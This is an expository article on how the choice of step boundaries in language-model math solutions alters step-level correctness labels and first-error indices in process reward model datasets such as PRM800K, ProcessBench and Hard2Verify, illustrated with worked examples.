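# How Step Segmentation Changes Step-Level Correctness Labels

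## What a step-level correctness label records

A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out its working before it gives an answer. Researchers call this working a chain of thought, a reasoning trace or a solution. A step-level correctness label marks one part of the solution, called a step, as right or wrong. Mathematics has no rule for where one step ends and the next begins, so someone has to decide before labelling starts. That decision is called the segmentation, and it can be as simple as starting a new step at every line break.

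### Why people label steps

Checking only the final answer takes less work, and for many problems a program can do it, but bad reasoning can reach a right answer. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts looked for the first mistake in 3,400 solutions by open-source models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found a wrong step in 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for problems from MATH (a standard collection of competition problems), and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of olympiad-level problems. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are no guide to current systems, but they rose with problem difficulty for every model in the study.

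Some problems, such as proofs, have no short answer to check. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade material line by line, and much of it was proofs. Even when a problem has a checkable answer, a wrong answer shows only that there is a mistake somewhere in the working, while a step label shows where it is.

Step labels are mainly used to train and test process reward models (PRMs), which score each step of a solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions and trained a PRM to predict, at the end of each step, whether the step was correct. They multiplied the step probabilities to score the whole solution. When the PRM picked the best of 1,860 attempts at each test problem, its pick was right 78.2% of the time, against 72.4% for a model trained only on final answers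 and 69.6% for a majority vote. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the two models' training sets differed in size and selection, but a smaller comparison on identical solutions also favored training on step labels. They also note that multiplying the probabilities slightly biases the score against solutions with more steps, so dividing the same solution into more steps could lower its score.

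A PRM can choose among finished solutions or supply the reward in reinforcement learning, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses its PRM for both. Researchers test a PRM by running it on solutions that people have already labelled and comparing its output with those labels. For example, the method in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) locates the error at the first step where the estimated validity of the solution so far drops below 0.5.

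### The formats

Lightman and colleagues had annotators label each step positive, neutral or negative, and their paper explains neutral in two ways. The main text uses it for ambiguous steps, such as one that is subtly misleading. The labelling instructions define a neutral step as correct, reasonable and easy to verify. A positive step must also make progress towards the solution, and every other step is negative. Whether a step makes progress depends heavily on where the solution is divided. A line that restates the problem is neutral on its own, but would be part of a positive step if the segmentation joined it to a following line that makes progress.

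Anyone who uses three-way labels must later decide how to treat neutral steps. Lightman and colleagues counted them as positive; counting them as negative lowered their main result only from 78.2% to 77.4%. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) excludes neutral steps when scoring models on VisualProcessBench, a test set with three-way labels.

A simpler format has two labels, correct and wrong, for every step. Pandit and colleagues used it on 1,860 steps from 200 solutions, and their annotators marked 1,080 of the steps correct. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, instead gives annotators seven labels, so that they can also record the type of error in a wrong step.

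The most compact format is the first-error index, a single number for the whole solution. In ProcessBench, the index is the position of the first wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 if every step is correct. Gadetsky and colleagues count from 1 and give an error-free solution of *T* steps the index *T* + 1. Either way, an eight-step solution has nine possible indices, while labeling each step correct or wrong allows 256 patterns. The full pattern determines the index, but reconstructing the pattern from the index requires a rule for labeling the steps after the first error, and these rules differ.

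The label format also affects measured performance. Pandit and colleagues asked models for the first-error index directly, then derived the index from the same models' labels on every step. Their score was the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one. Deriving the index raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered that of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers systems that use software tools, the strongest model labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. Some of this gap is expected because finding the first error also requires judging every earlier step correctly. Two independent judgements at 81.6% each would both be right about 67% of the time. The paper suggests that early mistakes cascade and hide their origin, which may also contribute.

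Some step labels, called rollout labels, estimate the chance of reaching the correct final answer instead of recording whether the step is correct. They come from sampling many continuations from the end of a step and counting how many reach that answer. Gadetsky and colleagues point out that the literature sometimes uses "PRM" for models that predict this chance instead of correctness. The two differ when a model can repair its own mistakes, since a wrong step may still lead to a right answer.

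### After the first error

Many projects stop labeling at the first error because it is unclear what "correct" would mean for later steps. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a step that computes *x* = 2 where the right value is 3. The later steps may apply algebra correctly to the wrong number, so one annotator could reasonably label them correct and another incorrect. The task in ProcessBench is therefore to identify only the earliest error.

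Lightman and colleagues also stopped labelling at the first mistake, and later papers cite them when discussing the ambiguity. Their own stated reasons were more practical: they wanted to keep labelling costs down and make a fair comparison with final-answer labels. Labels past the first mistake would have given the step-trained model an even larger information advantage. In the phase that produced most of their data, the task ended as soon as the annotator reached a negative step.

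A second solution to the problem is to label the text so far instead of the step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators for the first major mistake, marked every step before it correct and marked all the rest incorrect. Each label then answers the question of whether "the steps so far are correct". Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, state this formally. Write τ<sub>:t</sub> for the problem together with steps 1 to *t*, a stretch they call a prefix, and let *y*(τ<sub>:t</sub>) be 1 if it contains an error and 0 if it does not. Then

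*y*(τ<sub>:t+1</sub>) ≥ *y*(τ<sub>:t</sub>),

because adding text to a prefix cannot remove an error that is already in it. The labels can run 0, 0, 1, 1 but never return to 0, so the first-error index is enough to reproduce all of them. Up to and including the first error, a prefix label and a label on the single step agree. After it, the prefix label carries no news about the step at hand.

Pandit and colleagues instead label every step in Hard2Verify, and they count any step that derives from a mistake as wrong, even if its own working is sound. In an example from their instructions, step 1 claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, and both steps are wrong. Examiners sometimes give credit for correct work on a wrong earlier result, a practice known as "error carried forward". Hard2Verify forbids this, following competitions where only a fully correct solution earns full marks.

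An invented example shows how much the rules differ. A hall has 6 rows of 8 chairs, and 3 tables with 4 chairs each. A four-step solution for the total number of chairs has a mistake in the first step, which is pointed out in the last.

| Rule | 6 × 8 = 46 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 46 + 12 = 58 | Check: 6 × 8 = 48, so 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error carried forward | wrong | correct | correct | correct |
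| Wrong if it derives from a mistake (Pandit and colleagues) | wrong | correct | wrong | correct |
| Wrong from the first error onward (Uesato and colleagues) | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| First-error index only (Zheng and colleagues) | first error | no label | no label | no label |

The final "correct" in the second row is an inference. The check does not rely on the 46, so the rule gives no reason to mark the check wrong.

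Steps like that check are common in models that write long solutions and revise them as they go. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, argue that stopping at the first error discards such steps. Under their rules, a step that builds on an error is wrong, while a step that corrects the error or begins a sound new approach is correct. AudioProcessBench has nearly the same test, based on whether the step uses the earlier error as a "load-bearing premise". Yang and colleagues gave three existing PRMs two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one free of errors and one containing errors that were later repaired. The share accepted as correct fell from 98% on the error-free set to 88% on the repaired set for the best PRM, and from 79% to 27% for the worst. It is hard to say how much of this drop is failure, because a repaired solution still contains an error under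 the "steps so far" rule, and a PRM that rejects it may be applying the rule behind its training labels.

### A verdict on a stretch of text

Whichever rule applies, the annotator records one verdict for each step. Moving a step's boundaries can change its verdict, even when the annotator's view of the mathematics stays the same.

Take a calculation of two lines:

6 × 8 = 48
48 + 12 = 62

Suppose a solution has two lines, a correct multiplication followed by an incorrect addition. Each line holds one clause, meaning the smallest single claim or operation in a solution. If the text is split at the line break, the first step is correct, the second is wrong, and the first-error index, counting from 1, is 2. If the text is left whole, its only step contains an error, so that step is wrong and the index is 1. The annotator judges both clauses the same way in each case, but leaving the text whole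 removes the multiplication's "correct" label and raises the share of wrong steps from half to all. No experiment is needed to establish these differences, since they follow from the rule that a step containing an error is wrong.

The appendix of Uesato and colleagues' paper describes a solution that was marked wrong because of how it was split into steps. Each line of text counted as a step, and an annotator marked an empty line before the final answer as the first wrong step. The researchers would have accepted the solution. This single case doesn't show how often such errors happen. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) claims more generally that PRMs penalise valid partial steps because the text was cut at an awkward point, and that the field has no principled way to say where a "logical thought" begins and ends. This is a plausible argument about current practice, but the survey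 does not measure the effect.

Two sets of labels on the same solution can therefore differ for largely unrelated reasons. One is that the annotators may disagree about whether the solution contains an error. On solutions with a correct final answer, Uesato and colleagues' annotators gave the same verdict on the whole solution 87% of the time, which is only modestly more often than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

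Annotators may also agree that a solution has an error but disagree about which step to mark incorrect. This happens easily with omissions. If a proof never treats one of the cases it needs, no line contains the error, and one annotator may mark the step that set up the cases while another marks the conclusion. Hard2Verify sets a rule for this. When the main proof misses a case, annotators mark the last step incorrect. When the gap is in the derivation of an intermediate result, they mark the step that states the result.

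Annotators may also agree on both points, down to the same false equation, and still produce different labels because one of them labelled two short steps and the other labelled one long step. This disagreement, which comes from the segmentation alone, is the one discussed from here on. Annotators on the same project normally receive the same steps, so measuring their agreement cannot detect it. It shows up when someone compares labels across projects or divides a labelled solution again by a different rule.

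## Cutting a solution at newlines, at sentences or at units of reasoning

Common segmentation rules can divide the same short solution into very different steps. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained models to judge reasoning steps, and its appendix prints a small language model's answer to this problem: find f(5), where f(x) is x − 3 if x is at least 6, and f(f(x + 5)) if x is smaller. The table shows a shortened version of the answer, with one sentence per row and the number of the step it belongs to under each rule. The last two columns follow the paper, and the sentence column comes from splitting the same text at sentences.

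| Text, shortened | Sentence ends | Double line breaks | Units of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| To find f(5), use the recursive definition | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 < 6, so f(5) = f(f(10)) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Now evaluate f(10) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 ≥ 6, so f(10) = 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| So f(5) = f(7) | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Next, evaluate f(7) | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 ≥ 6, so f(7) = 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Thus f(5) = 4 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
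| The final answer is 4 | 9 | 7 | 3 |

The mathematics is right throughout, so this one text adds nine, seven or three "correct" labels to a dataset, depending on the rule.

### Newlines

Newline-based segmentation cuts a solution at every line break, or at every double line break (the blank line between paragraphs). It needs no model or human reader, takes almost no compute even on millions of solutions, and gives the same result every time. A PRM can also give its score at the break. Zheng and colleagues, for example, trained their own PRM with each label attached to the second character of a double line break.

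How well cutting at newlines works depends on what the writer used line breaks for. Lightman and colleagues built the PRM800K dataset from their 800,000 labels. They trained the model that wrote the dataset's solutions to put one step on each line, so every line break marks the end of a step.

This kind of training controls where the line breaks fall more reliably than how much reasoning each line contains. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* reports that the length of PRM800K's steps has a standard deviation of 71.7 tokens, which suggests very uneven lines. The training also requires a generator that the researchers can modify, and it doesn't help split solutions that already exist.

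Other projects take a model's ordinary output and cut it at double line breaks. The steps then depend on formatting, which varies from model to model and from one sample to the next. Zheng and colleagues found this in the solutions they collected from twelve models for ProcessBench. Some solutions had so many double breaks that the pieces were short and logically incomplete, while others put several parts of an argument into one long paragraph. If they had kept those breaks, differences in the models' step error rates would partly have reflected differences in formatting.

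Xiong and colleagues report that the small Qwen model in their examples tends to put a double line break both before and after a displayed equation, which separates the equation from the words that introduce it. In one example, an entire step reads "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" and the equation is the next step. The first step contains nothing to check, so an annotator would naturally label it "correct", or "neutral" where the format allows it. This layout therefore probably adds easy labels to a dataset. Xiong and colleagues did not have people label the fragments, so the size of the effect is unknown.

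Cutting at single line breaks can produce even worse fragments, because the markup for one formula often runs over several lines. In an ellipse problem that Zheng and colleagues reproduce, the mark that closes a displayed equation sits on its own line, so a rule that cuts at every line break would make that mark a step. The same problem occurred in practice when one of Uesato and colleagues' annotators marked an empty line as the first error.

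### Sentence ends

Sentence-based segmentation cuts at punctuation and ignores layout. A simple version ends a step at each full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, and sometimes at semicolons. A proper sentence splitter adds a list of exceptions, or a small trained model, to recognise full stops that do not end a sentence. Sentence-based segmentation takes only slightly more computation than cutting at newlines, and adding or removing blank lines should not change the steps.

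Splitting mathematical writing into sentences is difficult because many of its punctuation marks do not end sentences. A naive splitter can cut 3.14 in half, break a sentence after "i.e.", or mistake the factorial sign in 5! for an exclamation mark. Numbered lists cause the same problem. One solution in Xiong and colleagues' appendix lists its first condition as "1. When 5655 is divided by N", and a cut after the first full stop would produce a step containing only the number 1.

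Displayed equations cause the opposite error, because many have no final full stop. A sample solution in ProcessBench displays the equation 568° − 360° = 208° without a full stop and then continues "So, cos 568° = cos 208°." A splitter that cuts only at full stops would put the subtraction and the claim about cosines into one step. Semicolons are no more reliable, because they often separate two claims in prose but separate the coordinates of a point in some notations.

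Replacing each formula with a placeholder word before splitting, and putting the formula back afterwards, prevents cuts inside formulas. But someone still has to decide whether a displayed equation without a full stop ends its sentence.

Even a splitter that found every sentence boundary correctly would not always produce steps with one inference each. Two of the nine sentences in the f(5) solution only announce the next calculation. A sentence such as "*n* is even, so *n*² is divisible by 4 and *n*² + 1 is odd" contains two inferences, and one label has to cover both. These examples don't show how often sentence splitting causes such problems. None of the datasets compared at the end of this section splits solutions this way.

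### Having a model redo the paragraphs

Semantic segmentation tries to make each step a complete unit of reasoning, which requires someone or something to read the solution. Zheng and colleagues gave the job to a language model. Their stated reason was that annotators could not apply one standard consistently if some steps were fragments and others were whole arguments. They prepared each solution in this order:

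1. They replaced every line break with a space.
2. They asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model, to insert double line breaks while preserving the content.
3. They removed any solution whose final answer had changed.

The first operation keeps the model from copying the old breaks. The last was necessary because the model sometimes altered the text, in under 0.5% of cases according to Zheng and colleagues. It catches only alterations that change the final answer, so a solution would still pass if the model corrected a mistake in the middle and the answer stayed the same.

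Each label still describes the text it comes with, because the experts judged the reformatted version, and Zheng and colleagues note that such alterations may not affect the benchmark. The alterations matter more to anyone who wants to know how often the original models made mistakes, because a corrected slip would be missing from the count.

Their printed example is the ellipse problem mentioned above, which asks for one focus of

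(x − 6)²/25 + (y − 3)²/9 = 1,

the one with the larger x-coordinate. The original solution, by Qwen2-7B-Instruct, reads off the centre (6, 3) and the values *a* = 5 and *b* = 3. It then calculates √(25 − 9) = 4 and arrives at (10, 3). Its main equations stand on separate lines from the sentences that introduce them. After reformatting, the argument and nearly all the wording are the same, but the equations run on inside the paragraphs. The sentence announcing the distance calculation and the calculation itself now stand together.

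The formula markup also changed from dollar signs to bracket commands. This is harmless here, but it shows that "preserving the content" did not mean preserving every character.

The method requires running a large model once over every solution. It is also harder to reproduce than a newline rule, because a different model or another run of the same model may put the breaks elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues had experts label only the reformatted solutions, so ProcessBench cannot show how many labels the reformatting changed.

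### Having the writer mark the steps

A model can also mark step boundaries as it writes. Xiong and colleagues trained models to do this after first writing rules for what a step should be. Under these rules, each step must have a single purpose, such as setting up an equation or carrying out one self-contained calculation, and its logic must be continuous. A new step must begin when the solution enters a new phase, for example when it moves from solving for a variable to checking the answer, or when it inserts a side-note.

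To make training data, they had the model they planned to train write 16 solutions to each of 20,000 problems, and kept up to four with correct answers per problem. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model, then segmented each remaining solution eight times under the rules, for up to 640,000 segmentations. The researchers kept only those that followed the format and reproduced the original text exactly, a much stricter check than comparing final answers. They then fine-tuned the smaller model on these segmentations. It learned to mark the boundaries as it wrote, so no second model was needed to segment new solutions.

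Under this recipe, the smaller model learned where to put boundaries only from solutions with correct answers. It may place them just as well in solutions that go wrong, where the position of an error matters, but the training data doesn't guarantee this.

The trained models produced fewer steps than the original models, whose solutions Xiong and colleagues cut at double line breaks. The mean fell from 9.6 steps to 6.0 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 9.9 to 6.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on a standard set of 500 MATH problems hardly changed (44.2% against 44.7% for the smaller model, 73.3% for both versions of the larger one), so learning to mark steps does not seem to have made the models worse at math.

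The trained models wrote new solutions, so these means do not compare two ways of cutting the same solutions. Only the paper's printed examples do that, and in them the step count falls from 7 to 3, from 21 to 5 and from 12 to 4. Xiong and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the method, so they are not evidence of the average reduction.

The four-step example also shows that a model can apply written rules loosely. Its last step restates two equations, introduces the law of cosines while noting that it is not needed, adds the digits of a number and gives the final answer. Under the rules, a side-note begins a new step, so the law of cosines should have been a separate step.

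Pandit and colleagues obtained marked steps for Hard2Verify without any training. Their prompt asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for a detailed, formal proof, with a tag at the start and end of each step. The prompt did not define a step, which left step size to each model. Claude Sonnet 4 used the most steps. This is about the easiest way to get boundaries that follow the writer's own plan, and no second model can alter the text. It works only for solutions that have not yet been generated.

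It also relies on the writer to divide its work finely enough. The three models each answered 80 problems, and Pandit and colleagues kept 200 of the 240 solutions. They removed solutions with undesirable qualities, such as a small number of long, dense steps. This makes the remaining steps easier to grade, but the benchmark under-represents proofs written in that style.

### Whether a step has to make sense

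*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) proposes that any run of consecutive tokens can count as a step, which departs from the assumption that meaningful steps are better. Its method, OmegaPRM, uses binary search to find the first error. It samples continuations from the middle of a solution and checks whether any reach the correct answer. If any do, it searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half. The search stops when the remaining piece is shorter than one-sixteenth of the average solution.

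The target of sixteen pieces was a practical choice that roughly matches two existing datasets, PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, in which most solutions have fewer than 20 steps. Solutions in Math-Shepherd are cut by simple rules and labeled using rollouts. According to the paper, many of the resulting steps lack coherence, which is the basis for its hypothesis that PRM training does not need meaningful boundaries. This observation only weakly supports the hypothesis, because even if a PRM can be trained on incoherent steps, coherent ones might produce a better PRM.

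Solutions can be cut at arbitrary points here because the labels come from rollouts, and a model can continue a solution from any token, even in the middle of an equation. The hypothesis does not apply to human labelling, because a person cannot judge whether an unfinished equation such as "48 + 12 =" is correct.

Xiong and colleagues ran a more direct test, also with rollout labels. They trained judges, which are models that give a verdict on each step, on solutions cut at double line breaks and on solutions from the models that mark their own steps. They used two labelling rules. The first counts a step as good if at least one of 16 continuations from its end reaches the right answer. The second counts a step as good if the success rate after it, divided by the rate before it, is above a threshold. The table shows average ProcessBench scores for judges built on the 1.5-billion-parameter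 model.

| Labelling rule | Training | Double line breaks | Self-marked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success | Supervised | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| At least one success | Reinforcement learning | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Change in success rate | Supervised | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Change in success rate | Reinforcement learning | 31.0 | 36.2 |

With supervised training, segmentation made almost no difference to the average score, which fits the OmegaPRM hypothesis. But under the first labelling rule, self-marked steps gave a higher score on grade-school problems (39.3 against 33.7) and a lower one on MATH (32.1 against 37.1). With reinforcement learning, self-marked steps were better by about four to five points.

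Xiong and colleagues think that self-marking removes noisy, uninformative steps, and that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to such noise. Another possible explanation is that the judges trained by reinforcement learning wrote an analysis of the step before giving a verdict, while the supervised judges gave only a verdict. Having a complete unit may help more when a judge writes an analysis. The choice of test could also matter. ProcessBench's steps come from a model that was meant to produce complete units, so they were more familiar to judges trained on self-marked steps.

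Xiong and colleagues' detailed results from the same experiment give weak support to the survey's unmeasured claim that awkward cuts lead PRMs to penalise valid partial steps. On MATH solutions with a correct final answer, the judge trained on steps split at double line breaks matched 39.8% of the human labels, against 50.8% for a judge trained on self-marked steps. On solutions with a wrong final answer, the two were almost level, at 37.0% and 37.8%. Most of the MATH solutions with a correct answer contain no error, so the first judge was probably flagging more sound steps.

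Two tables in the paper give nearly identical scores for what looks like the same double-line-break run, but list it under different labelling rules, so the comparison above may pair the wrong runs. If so, the correct pairing still shows the judge trained on double line breaks doing worse on correct-answer solutions, but in three of ProcessBench's four groups of problems instead of all four. I would treat this as suggestive support for the survey's claim, and only for PRMs trained on rollout labels.

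The saving in computation is much clearer. The training set cut at double line breaks had about 5.46 million steps, and the self-marked set had 3.46 million, so at 16 continuations per step it needed about 32 million fewer.

### Sections for long reasoning

All of these rules work less well on models that reason at length before answering. Xiong and colleagues observed that most open models of this kind produce more than 150 steps per solution when their output is cut at double line breaks, with only about 30 tokens per step. They did not test their own method on such models.

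In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) grouped paragraphs into sections, each devoted to one sub-task. Their dataset, DeltaBench, has 1,236 long solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. They first cut each solution at double line breaks. GPT-4 then identified the first and last paragraph of each section and wrote a short summary of the section. GPT-4 didn't have to rewrite the solution, because it only had to point to existing paragraphs. The drawback is that a section cannot begin in the middle of a paragraph, even if that paragraph covers several sub-tasks.

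He and colleagues divided any section longer than 50 paragraphs again to keep the work manageable for annotators, so some sections may end before their sub-task does. The finished solutions have an average of 16 sections (ranging from 2 to 53) and 4,418 tokens. At 30 tokens per paragraph, that would be roughly 150 paragraphs per solution, or about nine per section.

A verdict on such a large unit does little to locate the mistake, so DeltaBench also records a finer position. Annotators judge whether each sub-task section contains an error, and if it does, they give the number of the paragraph where the first error occurs.

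### The schemes side by side

The table below lists the segmentation schemes. The datasets differ in their problems and writers, so a gap between two rows does not measure the effect of the segmentation rule alone.

PRM800K has about 10.7 labels per solution (800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions), but annotators usually stopped at the first wrong step, so complete solutions can be longer. PRMBench, a test set made by inserting errors into correct PRM800K solutions, has a mean of 13.4 steps according to the survey. For ProcessBench, the survey gives a mean of 7.1 steps, which matches the unweighted average of the means of its eight subsets. Weighting the subsets by number of solutions gives about 7.6.

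| Dataset or method | Rule | Who or what placed the boundaries | Mean steps per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | One step per line | The generator, trained to use this format | About 10.7 labelled steps |
| PRMBench | Steps taken from PRM800K | PRM800K's generator, before a model inserted errors | 13.4 |
| STEPWISER, comparison models | Double line breaks | The generator's ordinary layout | 9.6 (1.5B), 9.9 (7B) |
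| STEPWISER, trained models | Units of reasoning | The generator, trained on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's boundaries | 6.0 (1.5B), 6.8 (7B) |
| ProcessBench | Units of reasoning | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, after removal of all line breaks | About 7.6 |
| Hard2Verify | Steps declared in tags | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, while writing | 9.3 |
| DeltaBench | Paragraphs grouped by sub-task | GPT-4, with a limit of 50 paragraphs | 16 sections |
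| OmegaPRM | Length in tokens | Binary search | Target of 16 pieces |

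## Finding the first error when the boundaries move

A first-error index is the position of the first incorrect step, so it depends on both where the mistake is and how many steps the text before it is divided into. One annotated solution in PRM800K is short enough to check by hand.

### One false equation, cut three ways

The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The right answer is 40,000. The model's solution has 16 lines and arrives at 320,000. Its first two lines state the goal and the plan, which is to factor both numbers into primes. The third line says that

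200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ = 2⁹·5⁴.

The annotator rated the first two lines 0 (neutral) and this line −1 (wrong). The 13 lines after it have no labels.

The first equality is false, because 2⁵·10⁴ is 32 × 10,000, or 320,000. The second is true, because 10⁴ = 2⁴·5⁴ and 2⁵·2⁴ = 2⁹. The correct factorization of 200,000 is 2⁶·5⁵. The next ten lines factor 20! correctly, and the solution uses the 2⁹ from the false factorization only at the end.

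The table gives the first-error index for three ways of cutting this text, counting from 0.

| Cut | Steps | First wrong step | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step per line, as in PRM800K | 16 | 200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ = 2⁹·5⁴ | 2 |
| The same, with the third line cut between its equalities | 17 | 200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ | 2 |
| Four units of reasoning | 4 | The plan and the factoring of 200,000 | 0 |

The four units are factoring 200,000 (with the plan), factoring 20!, choosing the lowest powers, and doing the final calculation. This division follows the rule of Xiong and colleagues that a step should serve one objective, but the rule also allows other divisions. Putting the two planning lines in their own step would give five units and an index of 1.

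Cutting between the equalities leaves the first error's index at 2, but the wrong step no longer includes the true equality. If the mistake had been in the second equality, the same cut would have moved the index to 3.

How a solution is cut into steps also affects how much of it ends up in a dataset. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) keeps each solution up to and including its first incorrect step and discards the rest. For the 20! solution, this policy would keep three labelled steps under the line cut, two of them acceptable, but only one, labelled wrong, under the four-unit cut.

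### The factor-tree pair

After the mistake, the annotator also rated four other candidates for the third line. One of them, "I can use a factor tree to find the prime factors of 200,000", received 0. Another begins with the same words, continues after a colon with 200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ = 2⁵·2⁴·5⁴ = 2⁹·5⁴, and received −1. The original line, which is little more than the equation, also received −1.

The annotator, the problem and the preceding lines are the same for the whole set, so the false equation is the obvious reason for the lower rating. The factor-tree phrase is acceptable as its own step, but when it shares a line with the equation, the label "wrong" covers both. Splitting the longer candidate at its colon would make the phrase step 2 and the equation step 3, which would raise the first-error index from 2 to 3.

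This is one person's rating of one problem. The two candidates are separate samples from the model, so the annotator never labelled the longer one in two pieces. One pair can't show how often PRM800K puts a set-up phrase and its calculation on one line, or how far its indices would move on average under another rule. The error is also easy to find by multiplying out 2⁵·10⁴. When annotators are unsure whether an equation is wrong, the placement of the step boundary might affect their judgement in ways this pair doesn't show.

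### Counting the boundaries before the error

Suppose the cut doesn't change anyone's judgement of a clause, and a step is wrong whenever it contains a false clause. The first-error index, counted from 0, is then the number of boundaries before the first false clause. For "200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴", the index is 2 when each line is a step and 0 in the four-unit cut. Boundaries after the false clause don't affect the index.

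Separating a set-up phrase from its equation adds a boundary, which raises the index of every later step by one. Some solutions put every set-up phrase and every equation in its own paragraph, a layout that Xiong and colleagues found in a small Qwen model. If the fifth equation in such a solution is the first mistake, its index, counting from zero, is 9 when steps are split at double line breaks and 4 when each set-up phrase stays with its equation.

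*Reasoning Jury* (2026), in which several models judge a long solution and cite its steps by number, uses a rule that avoids some of these cuts. Because a double line break can fall in the middle of a derivation or a list of cases, the paper accepts one as a boundary only after a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. A break after "we have:" no longer counts, so the phrase stays with its equation. But a displayed equation without a full stop now runs into the next paragraph, which lowers the index of any later error.

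Merging steps lowers the index of the first error and makes the wrong step longer. When the 20! solution is divided into four units, one "wrong" label covers a false equality along with two sound planning lines and a true equality. If a dataset stores only the index, its users can't tell which part of the step was false.

Another option is to keep the segments small and let an error cover more than one. *STEPS* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, has a language model mark each error as a span of one to three consecutive segments. If a boundary splits a false claim, the span can include both halves. The amount of text in a span still depends on how long the segments are.

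In long solutions, the index of the first error can vary greatly with the segmentation. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, cut failed solutions at line breaks and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the first error that derailed each one. More than 60% of these errors came after the 50th step. DeltaBench, the dataset of long solutions divided by sub-task, has roughly nine paragraphs per section. At that rate, an error in the 51st paragraph would have an index of 6 if the steps were sections. The two projects used different solutions, so this comparison only gives a sense of scale.

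### Claims cut off from their conditions

Counting boundaries gives the wrong answer when the segmentation changes how an annotator judges a clause. For example, in "Suppose *n* is odd. Then *n*² + 1 is even," the second sentence is true under the assumption but false for every even *n*. If it becomes its own step and an annotator judges it without the assumption, they may report an error in a solution that has none. Showing the annotator the earlier text should prevent this when the assumption is only one sentence back.

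In long solutions the condition can be much further away, and the opposite mistake can also happen, when a false step looks correct by itself. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes part of a small model's solution to a logic puzzle about who lives in which house. Step 66 divides the solution into two cases. Step 90 contradicts the assumption of the first case, and step 112 correctly abandons that case. A PRM that scored the solution missed step 90 and flagged step 112 instead. Treating that flag as the first error would place the error 22 steps too late, on a correct step.

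ARBOR keeps a tree of the assumptions and results established so far, and compares each step with the branch it belongs to. Expert reviewers confirmed 78% of the unsupported deductions that ARBOR flagged, compared with 9% of those that the PRM flagged. The 9% is a poor guide to how PRMs perform on ordinary mathematics, because the PRM was built for mathematics but tested on logic puzzles, an arithmetic game and planning problems. Li and colleagues also set its threshold so that it flagged as much text as ARBOR did.

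A larger step would help here only if it contained both the assumption and the deduction. In this solution, it would have to run from step 66 to step 90, which includes work on the other case. The annotator would see the assumption in the same step as the deduction, but the label would cover 25 of the original steps.

Some false statements are only guesses that the writer is trying out. Under the guidelines in *TrajAudit* (2026), which studies AI agents that write and repair software, annotators mark a step as an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, and they ignore hypotheses it is still exploring. When steps are fine, the step marked as the error can therefore come several steps after the guess, but a coarse step may contain both the guess and the decision to act on it.

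### Corrections inside a step and across steps

Suppose a solution contains an error, followed two sentences later by a correction. If each sentence is a step, the sentence with the error is a wrong step, and the first-error index points to it. If each step is a whole section, and one section contains both the error and the correction, that section ends with the right result, and an annotator may reasonably find nothing to mark.

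In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang and colleagues use two rules to label the steps after an error. A step that builds on the error is also wrong ("error propagation"), while a step that corrects it or begins a sound new approach is correct ("error cessation").

The paper's appendix applies the rules to an 11-step solution about which of five runners has the second highest average speed. Step 5 reverses a division, giving Briana a speed of 0.625 instead of 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6. Steps 6 and 7 rank the runners using the false speed. Step 8 is presented as a recheck but repeats the reversed division. Step 9 mentions the false speed again, rejects it and calculates 1.6, and the last two steps confirm the new ranking. OpenAI's o1 model labelled steps 5 to 8 wrong and the other seven correct. Its labels seem fairly reliable, since human checkers accepted 96.3% of its judgements on the paper's test set.

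If steps 5 to 9 are joined into one section that compares the speeds, neither rule covers it, because both rules concern errors in earlier steps and this section contains both the error and its correction. The instructions given to o1 also say that a step containing an error scores 0. Read literally, this makes the section wrong, and the index, counted from 0, stays at 4. An annotator who judged the section by its result would call it correct, which would make the whole solution error-free, with an index of −1. In both cases, the labels no longer show that the solution carried a false number through four steps and then corrected it.

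Cutting step 9 into sentences causes the opposite problem. One sentence is only "But 4 / 2.5 = 0.625?", which an annotator could mark as a false equation or accept as a justified doubt. The rest of the step makes the question's purpose clear.

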